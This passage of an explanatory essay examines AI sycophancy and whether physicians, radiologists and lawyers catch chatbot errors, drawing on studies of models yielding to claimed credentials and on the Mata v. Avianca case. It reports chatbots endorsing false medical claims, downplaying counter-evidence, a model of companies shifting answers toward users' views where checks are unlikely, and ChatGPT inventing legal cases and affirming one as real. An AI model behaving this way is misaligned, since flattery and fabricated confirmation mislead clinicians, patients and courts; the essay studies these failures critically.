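The simulated user learns about the world only through the chatbot, never checks anything and gives every fact the same weight. A professional can do better on all three counts. (The simulations also give everyone the same chatbot, whereas a real one may defer more to a user who says she is a physician, as the next section discusses.)

Independent evidence can undo a lot of agreement. After six confirmations from the chatbot, the physician who was 90% sure of reflux puts the odds on it at 103 to 1. She then orders a blood test, assumed here to come back positive in 95% of heart attacks and 5% of other cases. A positive result divides her odds by 19, about as much as seven contrary replies from the chatbot would, but leaves her 84% sure of reflux. Without the six confirmations, she would have been 32% sure after the same result. The test changes her decision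 only if it is strong enough to outweigh the agreement she has already counted, or if she follows a rule of treating for a heart attack after a positive result, however sure of reflux she feels.

Ghosh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with equations borrowed from physics, without data from real users. They picture a belief as resting in one of two valleys, which sycophancy deepens, and show that genuine outside evidence can push it into the other valley if it is strong enough. In their equations, though, this evidence reaches the user through the chatbot, which looks it up online and can choose its sources. A chatbot that cherry-picks true facts is therefore harder to overcome than one that invents them. A blood test is safer because the chatbot has no control over the result, but it could still play the result down if the physician brought it back to the conversation. *Characterizing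 Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence in real conversations.

Outside checks help only if the expert makes them, and she has least reason to check an answer she agrees with. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that checking mainly surprising answers could encourage flattery. They model a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable in the user's field as it does in advertisements. Reliable sources tend to give bold answers, so if the user checks every answer equally often, the company's best policy is to exaggerate. If she mainly checks surprising answers, those close to her own view are less likely to be checked, and the best policy can be to shift answers towards that view. In one of their examples, the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer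 to 25% for a very surprising one, and the company then shifts about 85% of the chatbot's assessments towards the user's view. Cheng and Reshidi assume that companies tune their chatbots this way and don't show that any does.

A professional could check a random sample of the answers she agrees with. This would catch some false confirmations, though a confident user may become certain before she checks one. If she checks one reply in 20, she has a 46% chance of checking at least one of 12 confirmations, but only a 26% chance of checking at least one of six.

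She can also ask other people. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti's *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) points out that earlier models of spirals leave other people out. In its simulated social network, a few well-connected, informed people pulled everyone else out of a shared false belief. But the simulation assumes that these "teachers" move steadily towards the truth and ignore what others think. An expert plays that role when she is right, but her connections could spread the mistake when she is wrong.

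Experts should also be better at working out whom to trust. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) had 46 volunteers judge which of two boxes held more dots and then hear from virtual advisers. Even volunteers who never learned the right answers could tell good advisers from poor ones. Pescetelli and Yeung think people do this by noticing who agrees with them when they feel sure. The method works better for someone who is usually right. On two-choice questions, someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 82% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 58%, a gap of 24 points. For someone who is right only 60% of the time, the gap is 6 points.

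An expert who is right 90% of the time can judge advisers by how often they agree with her, as long as their judgments are independent of hers. This method fails with a sycophantic chatbot because its answers depend on what she already believes. A chatbot that always agreed with her would score 100%, while a perfect adviser would score only 90%, because it would disagree with her whenever she was wrong. She would therefore rate the chatbot higher.

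Experts differ most clearly from the simulated user in their skill at judging the quality of an argument. The naive user multiplies her odds by 1.5 for every reply, even if the chatbot is repeating itself. If 12 replies all restated one fact, she would go from 50% to 99% sure, while someone who noticed the repetition would count the fact once and reach only 60%. And if the physician saw that most of the chatbot's points fitted a heart attack nearly as well as reflux, she might multiply her odds by only 1.1 each time. She would then need 26 confirmations, rather than six, to become 99% sure of reflux.

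But she has to be equally strict with evidence on both sides. If she accepts every point for reflux at the full factor of 1.5 but criticises every point against it until it counts for only 1.1, her odds on reflux will rise even when the chatbot is impartial and 60% of its facts favour a heart problem. Starting from 90%, she would typically be 99% sure of the wrong diagnosis after about 23 rounds.

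## Do chatbots agree more readily with people who say they are experts?

A chatbot may treat a user differently if she says she is a physician. If it gives up correct answers more easily when a physician objects, it cancels some of the advantage of her knowledge. Researchers can test for this without human participants by sending a model the same false claim many times and changing who appears to be making it.

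### Medical claims from doctors, nurses and laypeople

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, reported in *Why LLMs Give In*. They took 500 health questions with verified answers, used a language model to write a plausible false claim for each, and had a licensed physician check the claims. They put the claims to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In half the trials the user made the false claim along with the question, and in the other half as an objection after the model had answered. The user spoke as a layperson, medical student, nurse or physician, and cited either no source, one invented study, or invented guidelines that "several leading experts" supported. In some trials the model's standing instructions contained the verified answer. The researchers ran each of the 48 combinations of these conditions ten times per model and question, for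 a total of 1.2 million trials.

When users objected to a correct answer with a false claim, the models gave in to 9.01% of claims from physicians, 8.15% from medical students, 5.77% from nurses, and 5.05% from laypeople. When the false claim came with the question, the models endorsed it less often, in 2.91% of trials with physicians and 2.01% with laypeople.

Ping and colleagues report that the odds of a chatbot giving in after an objection were 2.62 times as high for physicians as for laypeople. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of only 1.86. The 2.62 comes from a statistical model that compares the two roles on the same question and the same chatbot. The raw percentages are lower because they combine questions on which chatbots almost never give in with a few on which they often do. They are more useful for estimating how many errors get through.

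Every model gave in to physicians more often than to laypeople, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Layperson | Medical student | Nurse | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.33% | 0.41% | 0.40% | 0.50% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.87% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 5.08% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.35% | 13.08% | 5.59% | 8.53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.15% | 12.62% | 7.50% | 10.56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 9.78% | 12.69% | 13.21% | 20.81% |

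DeepSeek's model gave in to laypeople about 20 times as often as GPT-OSS-120B gave in to physicians. (GPT-OSS-120B also scored all the answers, including its own, but its verdicts closely matched those of two human raters.)

Two of the models deferred most to medical students, which is odd if they were responding to rank. The wording of the claims may explain this. The layperson's claim began "I read online that", the student's "In my medical coursework I learned that", and the physician's "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that". These openings differ in source and apparent confidence as well as credential. A model that gives more weight to coursework than to something read online could produce part of this pattern even if it ignored the user's job.

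Even when given the verified answer, the model still gave in 6.30% of the time after an objection, down from 7.80%, and 1.34% of the time when the claim came with the question, down from 3.73%. Compared with citing no source, citing invented guidelines raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08% when the claim came with the question, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% after an objection.

Ping and colleagues looked for an explanation in the written reasoning of two of the models. When the user cited invented sources, these models spent 24.1% of their sentences assessing the user's claim and evidence if the user was objecting to an earlier answer, compared with 18.2% if the user presented everything in one message. A model that has already answered may be able to examine the citation more fully. But the user also objected more forcefully when citing the guidelines ("I have to strongly disagree") than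 when citing no source ("I don't think that's right"), so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

### Does a higher rank carry more weight?

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models questions from American medical licensing exams, each followed by a hint that someone favored a particular wrong answer. The wrong answer was the same whether the hint attributed it to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician.

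Accuracy fell further as the rank of the person giving the hint rose. With the physician's hint, it dropped from a baseline of roughly 60% to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B. The paper also says the models had answered these questions correctly without a hint, which would make the baseline 100%. Because of this inconsistency, the ordering of the ranks is more reliable than the size of the drop. The four hints differed only in the person's title, unlike the roles in the previous experiment.

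The researchers then trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal state and predict which answer it encodes. Models process a question in a series of layers, and the hint had little measurable effect until a late layer. After that layer, on questions where Gemma had switched to the physician's answer, the probes found the correct answer about 5% of the time, down from above 90%. Guessing among four options would succeed 25% of the time, so the internal state now encoded the wrong answer.

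Joswin and colleagues conclude that the physician's authority erases the correct answer, but this is probably too strong. They trained the probes only on questions without hints, and a model could store the answer in a form that such probes can't detect. At least some of the relevant knowledge survived in one of their examples, which concerns a diabetic who has gone three days without insulin. Gemma correctly reasons that his bicarbonate will be low, then picks the physician's option, in which bicarbonate is high.

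### Experiments that found little effect

A user's stated expertise seems to have little effect on how accurately chatbots answer trivia questions. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 general knowledge and science questions with short, definite answers. The user suggested an answer after claiming to be an expert in the area, an expert in another area or not an expert at all. Accuracy differed by at most two percentage points among these three claims, whether the suggested answer was right or wrong.

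The users' suggestions did affect the models, since every model did worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. Other changes of wording also had large effects. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 0.16, and writing "we think the answer is" lowered it by 0.29. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the second result may be partly artificial, because "we" might lead a model to continue the user's scenario instead of answering the question.

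Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *When Truth Is Overridden*, which tested seven models of about seven billion parameters each. On exam questions from 57 subjects, the models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user's level in the field as beginner, intermediate or advanced changed the agreement rate by no more than 4.4% for any model. In the model they describe in most detail, the three levels of expertise produced nearly identical internal states, which suggests that the model barely distinguished between them.

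### What could explain the disagreement?

Small size alone doesn't prevent expertise from influencing a model's answers. Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both Joswin's experiment, where a physician's hint had a drastic effect, and Wang's, where expertise had almost none. One difference is that Joswin's hint came from a third person, while Wang's user claimed to be the expert. Seo's results show the same split within a single study. It may be reasonable to give a reported expert more weight, since anyone can type "I am an expert". However, a third-person version of Wang's prompts produced less agreement than the first-person version, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

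Seo and colleagues point to the type of question as an explanation, because earlier studies often used questions with disputable answers. But the medical experiments also used questions with verified answers, so this explanation doesn't fit them. The subject could matter because board-certified physicians are familiar authorities in the text that models learn from, while trivia has no equivalent qualification. The follow-up format probably contributes too, since Ping's gap between physicians and laypeople was about four percentage points after an objection and one point without it.

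The most informative comparison is in Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*. Their questions came from medical exams, with one right answer each, and the user made a single suggestion without any later pushback. It began either "I think the correct answer is" or "I am a Medical Expert, I think". The suggestion was always wrong, and accuracy fell by the following amounts:

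| Model | No credential (points) | "Medical Expert" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.2 | 19.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.5 | 19.3 |

All six models did worse when the user claimed to be an expert, even though the wording was close to Seo's, so the subject matter is a more likely explanation for the difference in results than pushback, question type or the use of a third person. The findings need replication, though, because the paper is inconsistent. Its discussion describes GPT-5.2 as resistant to the expert, which contradicts its table. It also reports that some reasoning models did far worse when the user claimed expertise, but the detailed results list identical scores for them with and without the credential.

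The effect also depended on where the credential appeared. Most of it disappeared when the researchers moved the credential into the standing instructions ("You are an assistant to a medical expert") and left only a plain "I think" in the user's message. The models had much the same information about the user in both cases. If they had a fixed tendency to obey experts, the move would have made little difference, so they may be reacting to an assertive sentence next to the suggested answer.

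Results were more mixed in a test with medical images. In *EchoBench*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models misleading prompts written as if by patients, students and physicians, and concluded that models are more sycophantic towards perceived authority. But GPT-4.1 accepted the wrong answer 50.3% of the time from overconfident physicians and 63.4% of the time from patients citing the internet. Averaged over the three kinds of prompt for each role, GPT-4.1 yielded to physicians about 4 percentage points less often than to patients, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet yielded to physicians about 3 points more often. Each role's prompts expressed a different bias in different words, so the study can't isolate the effect of the credential.

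### What do the leading models do?

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, which researchers can run cheaply, keep unchanged and inspect internally. The most relevant exceptions are GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, both since replaced by newer models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four more recent models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. A wrong answer attributed to a professor, textbook or other credible source changed these models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers sided with the source more often than with the user.

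So recent models respond to expertise, but the experts in that study were third parties rather than the users. No published test appears to have measured whether the newest models defer more to users who claim a credential.

A stated role can also change what a model recommends. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) described the same mental health cases to 41 models in the words of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. Many models gave clinicians the kind of reply they might get in a consultation, and gave caregivers and patients simpler advice with more hedging. This is mostly sensible, since clinicians can use a fuller answer, but they may get fewer warnings that a plan could be wrong. The clinician's messages used terse medical shorthand and the patient's used misspelled, casual prose, so the models may have been responding to style as well as role.

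### When is it reasonable to defer to an expert?

An expert's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to a patient's pain coming from his heart and 20% to reflux, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the heart. The user thinks it's reflux. If laypeople are right about such cases 60% of the time, a layperson's opinion should divide those odds by 1.5 (60/40), which lowers the probability that it's the heart to 73%. If physicians are right 90% of the time, a physician's opinion should divide the odds by 9 (90/10), which raises the probability of reflux to 69%. Both calculations assume that the user's errors are independent of the model's.

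Claimed expertise deserves less weight than verified expertise because the model can't check it. Suppose physicians are right 90% of the time and laypeople 60%. If only half of the users who say they are physicians really are, and the rest judge like laypeople, the group is right 75% of the time. When one of these users disagrees with an answer the model was 80% sure of, the model should divide its odds by 3, which leaves it 57% sure. If the model had been 99% sure, disagreement from a real physician should only lower that to 92%.

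Many experiments can't distinguish this sort of updating from sycophancy, because the supposed expert is always wrong. A model that gave experts the right weight would score badly on such a test. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models follow human experts more than they follow other AI models, but notes a related problem with its design. The experimenters chose at random whether each source agreed with the right answer, so the expert label was unrelated to reliability.

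*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested both correct and incorrect endorsements. One DeepSeek model answering medical questions gained more accuracy from correct endorsements, and lost more from incorrect ones, when the endorser had more expertise. We would expect this from a model that treats expertise as evidence, although it could still be giving expertise too much weight.

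*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how much a model's expressed support for a claim rises with the support implied by the user's question. This shows how much the model defers to the user, but not whether the deference is justified. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) also measures whether the user's opinion moves the model closer to or further from the answer that Bayes' rule would give.

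Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, used the model's own uncertainty. They asked six open-weight models each question 100 times, and GPT-5.4 50 times, and recorded the share *p* of replies that chose each answer. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

*H* is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. The researchers then suggested a new, wrong answer and counted how often the model switched. They classed switching at *H* = 0 as pure sycophancy, because uncertainty about the original answer couldn't explain it. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when *H* was 0 and 21.9% of the time when it was higher.

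Guo and colleagues also varied the source of the suggestion. It was worded neutrally, introduced with "I believe the correct answer is", or attributed to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched answers more often when the suggestion came from the experts. On the economics questions, Mistral 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 did so even when they were certain, which looks like excessive deference. For GPT-5.4, the panel changed only how switching rose with the model's uncertainty, which is easier to defend. Here too the expert was a third party, not the user, and a panel's opinion is stronger evidence than one person's. They suggest that an assistant for physicians should be more open to correction than one for patients, which makes sense when the model is unsure.

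Making models less deferential across the board can lead them to disregard good sources. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the rate was still only 27% for Opus 5, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy also made the models less responsive to good sources. Agreement changed little when the researchers told models that only an independent grader, and not the user, would see the answer. This suggests that the models were giving the claim too much weight as evidence, rather than trying to please.

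A model that weighs the physician's opinion correctly can still mislead her. In the example above, her opinion moved the model's estimate from 80% for a heart problem to 69% for reflux, which is the right conclusion from their combined information. But if she treats that 69% as an independent second opinion and combines it with her own 90%, she counts her own judgment twice and becomes 95% sure of reflux. A reply that explained what the model had concluded before she gave her opinion would serve her better.

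### How much of the expert's advantage survives?

Suppose laypeople would be wrong on 400 of 1,000 medical questions and physicians on 100. Each person puts every wrong belief to a chatbot that knows the right answer, and objects when it corrects them. These error rates are assumed, but Ping's results supply the rates at which models give in. Multiplying the two gives the number of errors that the chatbot ends up endorsing:

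| Model | Layperson's errors endorsed | Physician's errors endorsed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 20.2 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.4 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.6 | 10.6 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 39.1 | 20.8 | 1.9 |

The physician makes a quarter as many errors as the layperson, but the model would endorse about half as many errors from her as from the layperson. She loses this advantage completely if the model is more than four times as likely to endorse each of her errors, as Qwen3 was. Qwen3 would endorse about five of her 100 errors and three or four of the layperson's 400.

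A layperson who falsely claimed to be a physician would do worst of all, with a layperson's errors and a physician's influence. Across the five models, he would get about 36 errors endorsed instead of 20. (A later section discusses how products should treat credentials.)

The models still rejected 91% of the physician's false claims, so a chatbot could correct far more of her mistakes than it endorsed, provided she accepted the corrections. But the illustration assumes that her errors are no harder for the model to catch than a layperson's. They probably are harder, because her training has already corrected the easy ones. Guo's results suggest that models agree with false claims more often when they are uncertain, so a chatbot could well endorse more than nine of her errors.

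## Do professionals catch an AI's mistakes better than other people?

Professionals seem to resist a chatbot's own mistakes better than other people do, but how much better varies a great deal from one task to another. A physician, for example, can compare the chatbot's answer with her own. She doesn't have that check when the chatbot agrees with a mistake she has already made.

### Laypeople, students and doctors

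*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) provides the strongest evidence that expertise protects users. The researchers showed each of 623 laypeople 12 photographs of moles and asked whether each mole was harmless or a melanoma, a skin cancer. An AI system's verdict was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the verdict and the system's confidence in it. Others also saw an explanation, such as a heat map, a set of similar images or a paragraph written by the language model GPT-4V.

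The paragraphs had the largest effect. Laypeople's accuracy changed as follows once they had the AI's help:

| AI's verdict | Verdict only (points) | Verdict with written explanation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| Wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |

The other system made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V wrote a case for it, whether it was right or wrong. For example, when the system mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote in support that the mole's two halves didn't match. Laypeople still became more accurate overall because the system was right five times out of six. On these figures, the diagnoses and written explanations would have made them less accurate only if the system had been right less than about 61% of the time.

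The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. The AI was right about 79% of the time. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whatever explanation came with its answer. Written explanations also made the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, while laypeople's confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

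Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks aren't directly comparable, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more. The share who were right only when the AI was right was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, but for a less experienced user the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

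### How strong is that evidence?

Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the photographs, so they had very little accuracy to lose. Together they saw about 380 photographs that the AI got wrong, and at that rate they would have diagnosed only about 44 of them correctly by themselves. If a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, her score stayed the same, so the accuracy figures can't show how often this happened. Laypeople were right about 70% of the time without the AI and had only two answers to choose from, so their scores fell whenever a wrong verdict changed their minds.

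The comparison with students has a similar weakness. A student who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose the photographs it got wrong would still count as deferring to it. Some of the 7-point difference may therefore reflect the students' weaker knowledge of dermatology. The same problem affects the study's finding that the most deferential participants had been the least accurate without help.

The physicians also left much of the AI's good advice unused. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, far below the AI's 79%. The correct diagnosis was among their three about 60% of the time, so they probably often listed the AI's answer below their own. Putting one's own answer first does protect against bad advice.

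*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues. Physicians scored 76% on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why access to GPT-4 helped so little. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or they may have written poor prompts.

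### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

An earlier experiment with specialists was less encouraging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

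| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestions were wrong. Even then, the most experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time. In *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch says he had expected wrong suggestions to sway less experienced readers but was surprised that they also affected the most experienced.

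The percentages, which also appear in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, compare readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, not to unaided readings, so the drops combine the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. Sánchez adds that the error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway even experienced specialists, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a screening clinic.

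Later experiments have found more protection among the most experienced professionals. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes raised false alarms. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only nine readers in the study, the result for very experienced readers depends on very few people.

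In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists on invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Trainees in their first three years chose the right management 45.3% of the time when the estimate was misleading, compared with 77.3% when it was sound. Trainees in their fourth or fifth year did almost as well with misleading estimates as with sound ones (89.3% and 90.7%). Their median confidence in the misleading estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the junior trainees.

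Expertise may have helped more in these cases than it usually would. The trainees read written descriptions of the scans, so someone had already picked out the relevant findings, and the trainees mainly had to apply the standard rules. The misleading estimates also differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. A senior trainee who reads a description of an obvious cancer can easily reject a low risk estimate, much as the judges discussed earlier could ignore politics when a legal rule set out what mattered.

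An AI may also fail to flag something, which leaves the expert with no claim to examine. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 sets of mammograms. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. They had the skill to find many of these cancers but apparently used it less when the AI marked nothing. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

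### Wrong advice from a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

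Doctors given sound ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second group, which had flawed recommendations in three of the six cases. If the reasoning scores cover all six cases and the errors had no effect on the other three, the second group lost an average of about 28 points on the flawed cases. That average includes doctors who never looked at the advice, since only about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

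All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course didn't prevent the harm, but the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm because there was no untrained group. The trial also had no laypeople, who might have been harmed more, and it mainly compared good advice with bad advice rather than senior doctors with junior ones.

Doctors may trust an AI no more than they trust a colleague. Sánchez cites an experiment that attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell about equally in both cases. If so, telling doctors to be sceptical of AI in particular would not address the errors they make by following wrong advice from other people.

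A warning about the specific answer may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a similar trial with 72 physicians with AI training and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also learned how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests and saw a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings, although the margin of error was about 6 points. The trial didn't test the general accuracy figure and the traffic light separately, so we can't tell which helped.

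### When the doctor and the AI give the same wrong answer

A doctor may give the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without having copied it, because hard cases mislead people and machines in similar ways. To measure this overlap, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro ran an AI assistant in the background of 260 simulated consultations and showed its suggestions to the doctor in only some of them (*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 2026).

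When the assistant was wrong and its suggestion was hidden, the 13 family doctors made the same mistake 38.8% of the time. When they could see the suggestion, the figure was 55.8%. The suggestion may therefore have caused an extra 17 mistakes per 100 of these consultations, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study that simply counted matches would have blamed the AI for all 56. (The company that makes the assistant is among the researchers' affiliations.)

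The same caution applies to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 20 cases to 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same answer about 25 to 31% of the time if they saw little or no explanation, and 30% if they saw step-by-step reasoning. If the wrong diagnosis came first in a list of five possibilities, they gave it 63 to 80% of the time.

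Many radiologists might have reached the first two figures without any AI. The third is harder to explain that way, though GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format and was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases. The list of alternatives may have given the radiologists the impression that GPT-4 had already done the comparison for them, rather than encouraging independent thought as might be expected.

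Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate overall than those who worked alone, and Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped them find and correct GPT-4's errors. In the skin study, written explanations helped physicians less than any other format, but the difference was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that GPT-4V wrote its explanations to justify a diagnosis that another system had already made. Experts can look for a faulty step in an argument, but they couldn't use these explanations to find where the other system had gone wrong.

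### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Mata v. Avianca* was a lawsuit in a New York federal court over an injury a passenger said he suffered on a flight. His lawyer Steven Schwartz, who had practised for about 30 years, used ChatGPT to look for earlier cases that supported the claim, and it invented several. When Schwartz asked whether one of them, *Varghese*, was real, ChatGPT answered that it was. In June 2023 the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

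Schwartz knew how to look up a case, but he told the court that he hadn't realised ChatGPT could make one up. When he asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, he was checking a source against itself, as the manic man described earlier did when he asked the chatbot whether its answers were correct. Other legal experts did eventually catch the mistake, when Avianca's lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them. They had a professional reason to doubt the filing and no stake in its being right.

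Many similar cases have followed. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI. By late 2025 it listed several hundred decisions from multiple countries. Many involve people who represented themselves, so the total includes more than lawyers' mistakes.

We also can't use the database to estimate how often lawyers fail to catch an invented case, because nobody knows how many filings they prepare with AI. If 500 filings had contained invented citations, that would be 1% of 50,000 AI-assisted filings but 0.01% of 5 million. The database also leaves out the fakes that lawyers caught and deleted before filing, and those that no judge or opponent noticed.

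Comparing the error rates of lawyers and people who represent themselves would require the total number of AI-assisted filings from each group. Suppose lawyers were responsible for 40% of the listed cases but had prepared 90% of all AI-assisted filings. People without lawyers would then have an error rate 13.5 times as high as the lawyers' rate, even though they accounted for only 60% of the listed cases. Courts might also scrutinise the two groups differently.

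Still, the lawyers' cases show that professionals don't always check an AI's output, even when they know how. An invented citation is among the easiest AI errors to detect, because a lawyer only has to search for the case in a legal database, not judge whether the argument is sound.

### When does expertise work?

Expertise helps most if the professional reaches her own answer before she sees the AI's. Any clash between the two can then alert her to a possible mistake. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 two-choice questions and gets 900 right. An expert who is right 90% of the time and a layperson who is right 60% of the time answer the same questions independently:

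| | Expert | Layperson |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that clash with the user's answer | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Clashes in which the AI is right | 90 | 360 |
| Share of clashes in which the AI is wrong | 50% | 14% |

The expert disagrees with the AI in 180 cases, and the AI is wrong in half of them, so she has a good reason to investigate each one. The layperson disagrees with it in 420 cases, and the AI is right in six out of every seven. Unless he can find out more, his best policy is to defer every time, which means adopting all of the AI's errors. The laypeople in the skin study may therefore have been sensible to follow the AI, even though this sometimes led them to wrong answers.

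An expert's advantage shrinks if the AI's answer influences hers. In the skin study, about half the participants saw the AI's verdict before answering. Among physicians who received written explanations, seeing the verdict first raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the AI was right. But the researchers had divided the physicians among eight versions of the experiment, with about 19 in each, so this increase amounts to only three or four people. Physicians' final accuracy across all the photographs was about the same whether they saw the AI's verdict before or after giving their first answer.

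Human colleagues influence one another in a similar way. Two people read each mammogram in British breast screening, and *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that they agree more often when the first reader is more experienced. It also cites earlier research in which second readers who could see the first reader's opinion were more likely to call a woman back for tests if the first reader had done so. The British study found no harm to the screening service's results, so this influence isn't necessarily bad when the first reader is good.

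Zewe's article for MIT News, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, suggests making users commit to a diagnosis before the AI offers other possibilities. This seems sensible and easy to do, but the evidence for it is weaker than the article makes it sound, because each version of the skin experiment included so few physicians.

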